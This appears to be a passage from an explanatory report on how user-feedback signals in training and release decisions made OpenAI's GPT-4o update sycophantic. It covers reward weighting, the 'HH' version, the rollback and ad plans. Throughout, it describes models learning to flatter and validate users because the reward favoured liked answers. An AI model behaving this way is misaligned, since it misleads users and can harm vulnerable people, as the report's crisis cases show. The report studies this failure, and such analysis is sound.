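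An invented example shows how changing the weights could do this. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction 0.3 higher than an agreeing answer, while the signal from users scores the agreeing answer 0.5 higher. With a weight of 25% on users' feedback, the correction leads by 0.75 × 0.3 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.1. With equal weights, the agreeing answer leads by 0.1. If the reference model gives the two answers equal probability and β is 0.1, the ideal trained model goes from agreeing 27% of the time to 73%. Only the weights have changed, but the combined reward now meets the condition Shapira and colleagues derived for training to amplify agreement.

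OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but OpenAI's release process had no test for it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

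The company then added sycophancy tests to the process. It also committed to treating behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good, and to giving more weight to hands-on testing. It planned to let volunteers try some models early and promised to announce even subtle updates.

These accounts come from OpenAI, which had the training records, and they include admissions against its own interest. However, OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published the reward weights or the A/B test results. The tests had a comparison group, but their measures did not capture sycophancy. OpenAI says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Isolating the effect of the thumbs signal would require training the same model with and without it, much as Meta did with hearts.

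### Return visits and the decision to release

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure for the product team. Engineers narrowed many candidate versions of the update to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in A/B tests, users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

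The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users, but OpenAI released it anyway. Staff later concluded that HH behaved this way because training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

Users' reactions therefore influenced the result twice, first as a reward during training and then in the choice between finished versions. The second step resembles best-of-N sampling, but it selects among whole models instead of answers. Choosing among a handful of models is weak selection, but here it favoured the version that staff already considered sycophantic.

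The reporting also suggests that OpenAI's initial plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction may not be a simple fix. HH also did well on daily return rate, which covers a longer period than a thumbs-up. The test may have been too short for people to tire of the flattery, or some of them may have liked it.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the reporters that the company builds ChatGPT to help people reach their goals, and that it pays attention to whether they return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". That inference is reasonable for many users, but not for all. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Frequent use is therefore a poor sign that a person is doing well, whether it harmed these users or people who were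 already struggling used ChatGPT more.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. These cases can't show how many of the crises the reward caused. Not all of them involved HH, which was the default for only a few days. The late-March version that replaced it also had problems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, so the thumbs signal added in April is unlikely to fully explain the sycophancy.

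People involved in training GPT-4o told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model owed much of its popularity to training on head-to-head comparisons of responses, which ChatGPT showed to users millions of times a day (*Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, December 2025). This is the usual pairwise preference training, with users as the raters. Versions trained heavily on these comparisons showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning. Engineers kept using the data for later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe.

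### User feedback and advertising since the rollback

OpenAI remained interested in user feedback. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which validated users less, and some people complained that it was cold. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set goals including a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report in the *Journal* that Altman called in early December for "better use of user signals" to improve ChatGPT, and that he believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of the approach. One person who had worked on GPT-4o described its effect on daily use as a "wow" bump. These reports show what managers wanted, but not which rewards OpenAI used to train its later models.

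Advertising gives a company another reason to want people to return. On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced tests of ads for American users of ChatGPT's free service and cheapest subscription in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). It promised that ads would not influence answers and said, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." Goldman (2026) reported in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* that Google had said on 14 January that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app.

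The pledge is narrower than a promise not to optimise for engagement. Someone who asks one quick question every morning counts as a daily user but spends very little time with the model. A company could keep the pledge and still choose between models by how many users return, or train them on thumbs-up data.

The advertising system is much closer to a recommender than to a chat model, because it chooses among ads that businesses supply. By August 2026, advertisers could have the system favour clicks likely to lead to a purchase or another result they wanted (AdNews, *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT Ads*, 2026). In October, Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, described a custom language model that infers from several messages what a user wants and runs the auctions for ad space. ChatGPT then had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Building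 advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). OpenAI also said that it checks whether a conversation is suitable for ads, which helps keep ads away from emotionally vulnerable users (*OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT*, 2026).

If OpenAI keeps ads and answers separate, as it says it does, a click on an ad can change which ads people see but not what the chat model writes. Feedback on the answers can affect the model's reward more directly. The January principles allow this, because they commit OpenAI to giving the most helpful answers, and OpenAI uses thumbs-up ratings as one measure of whether an answer helped.
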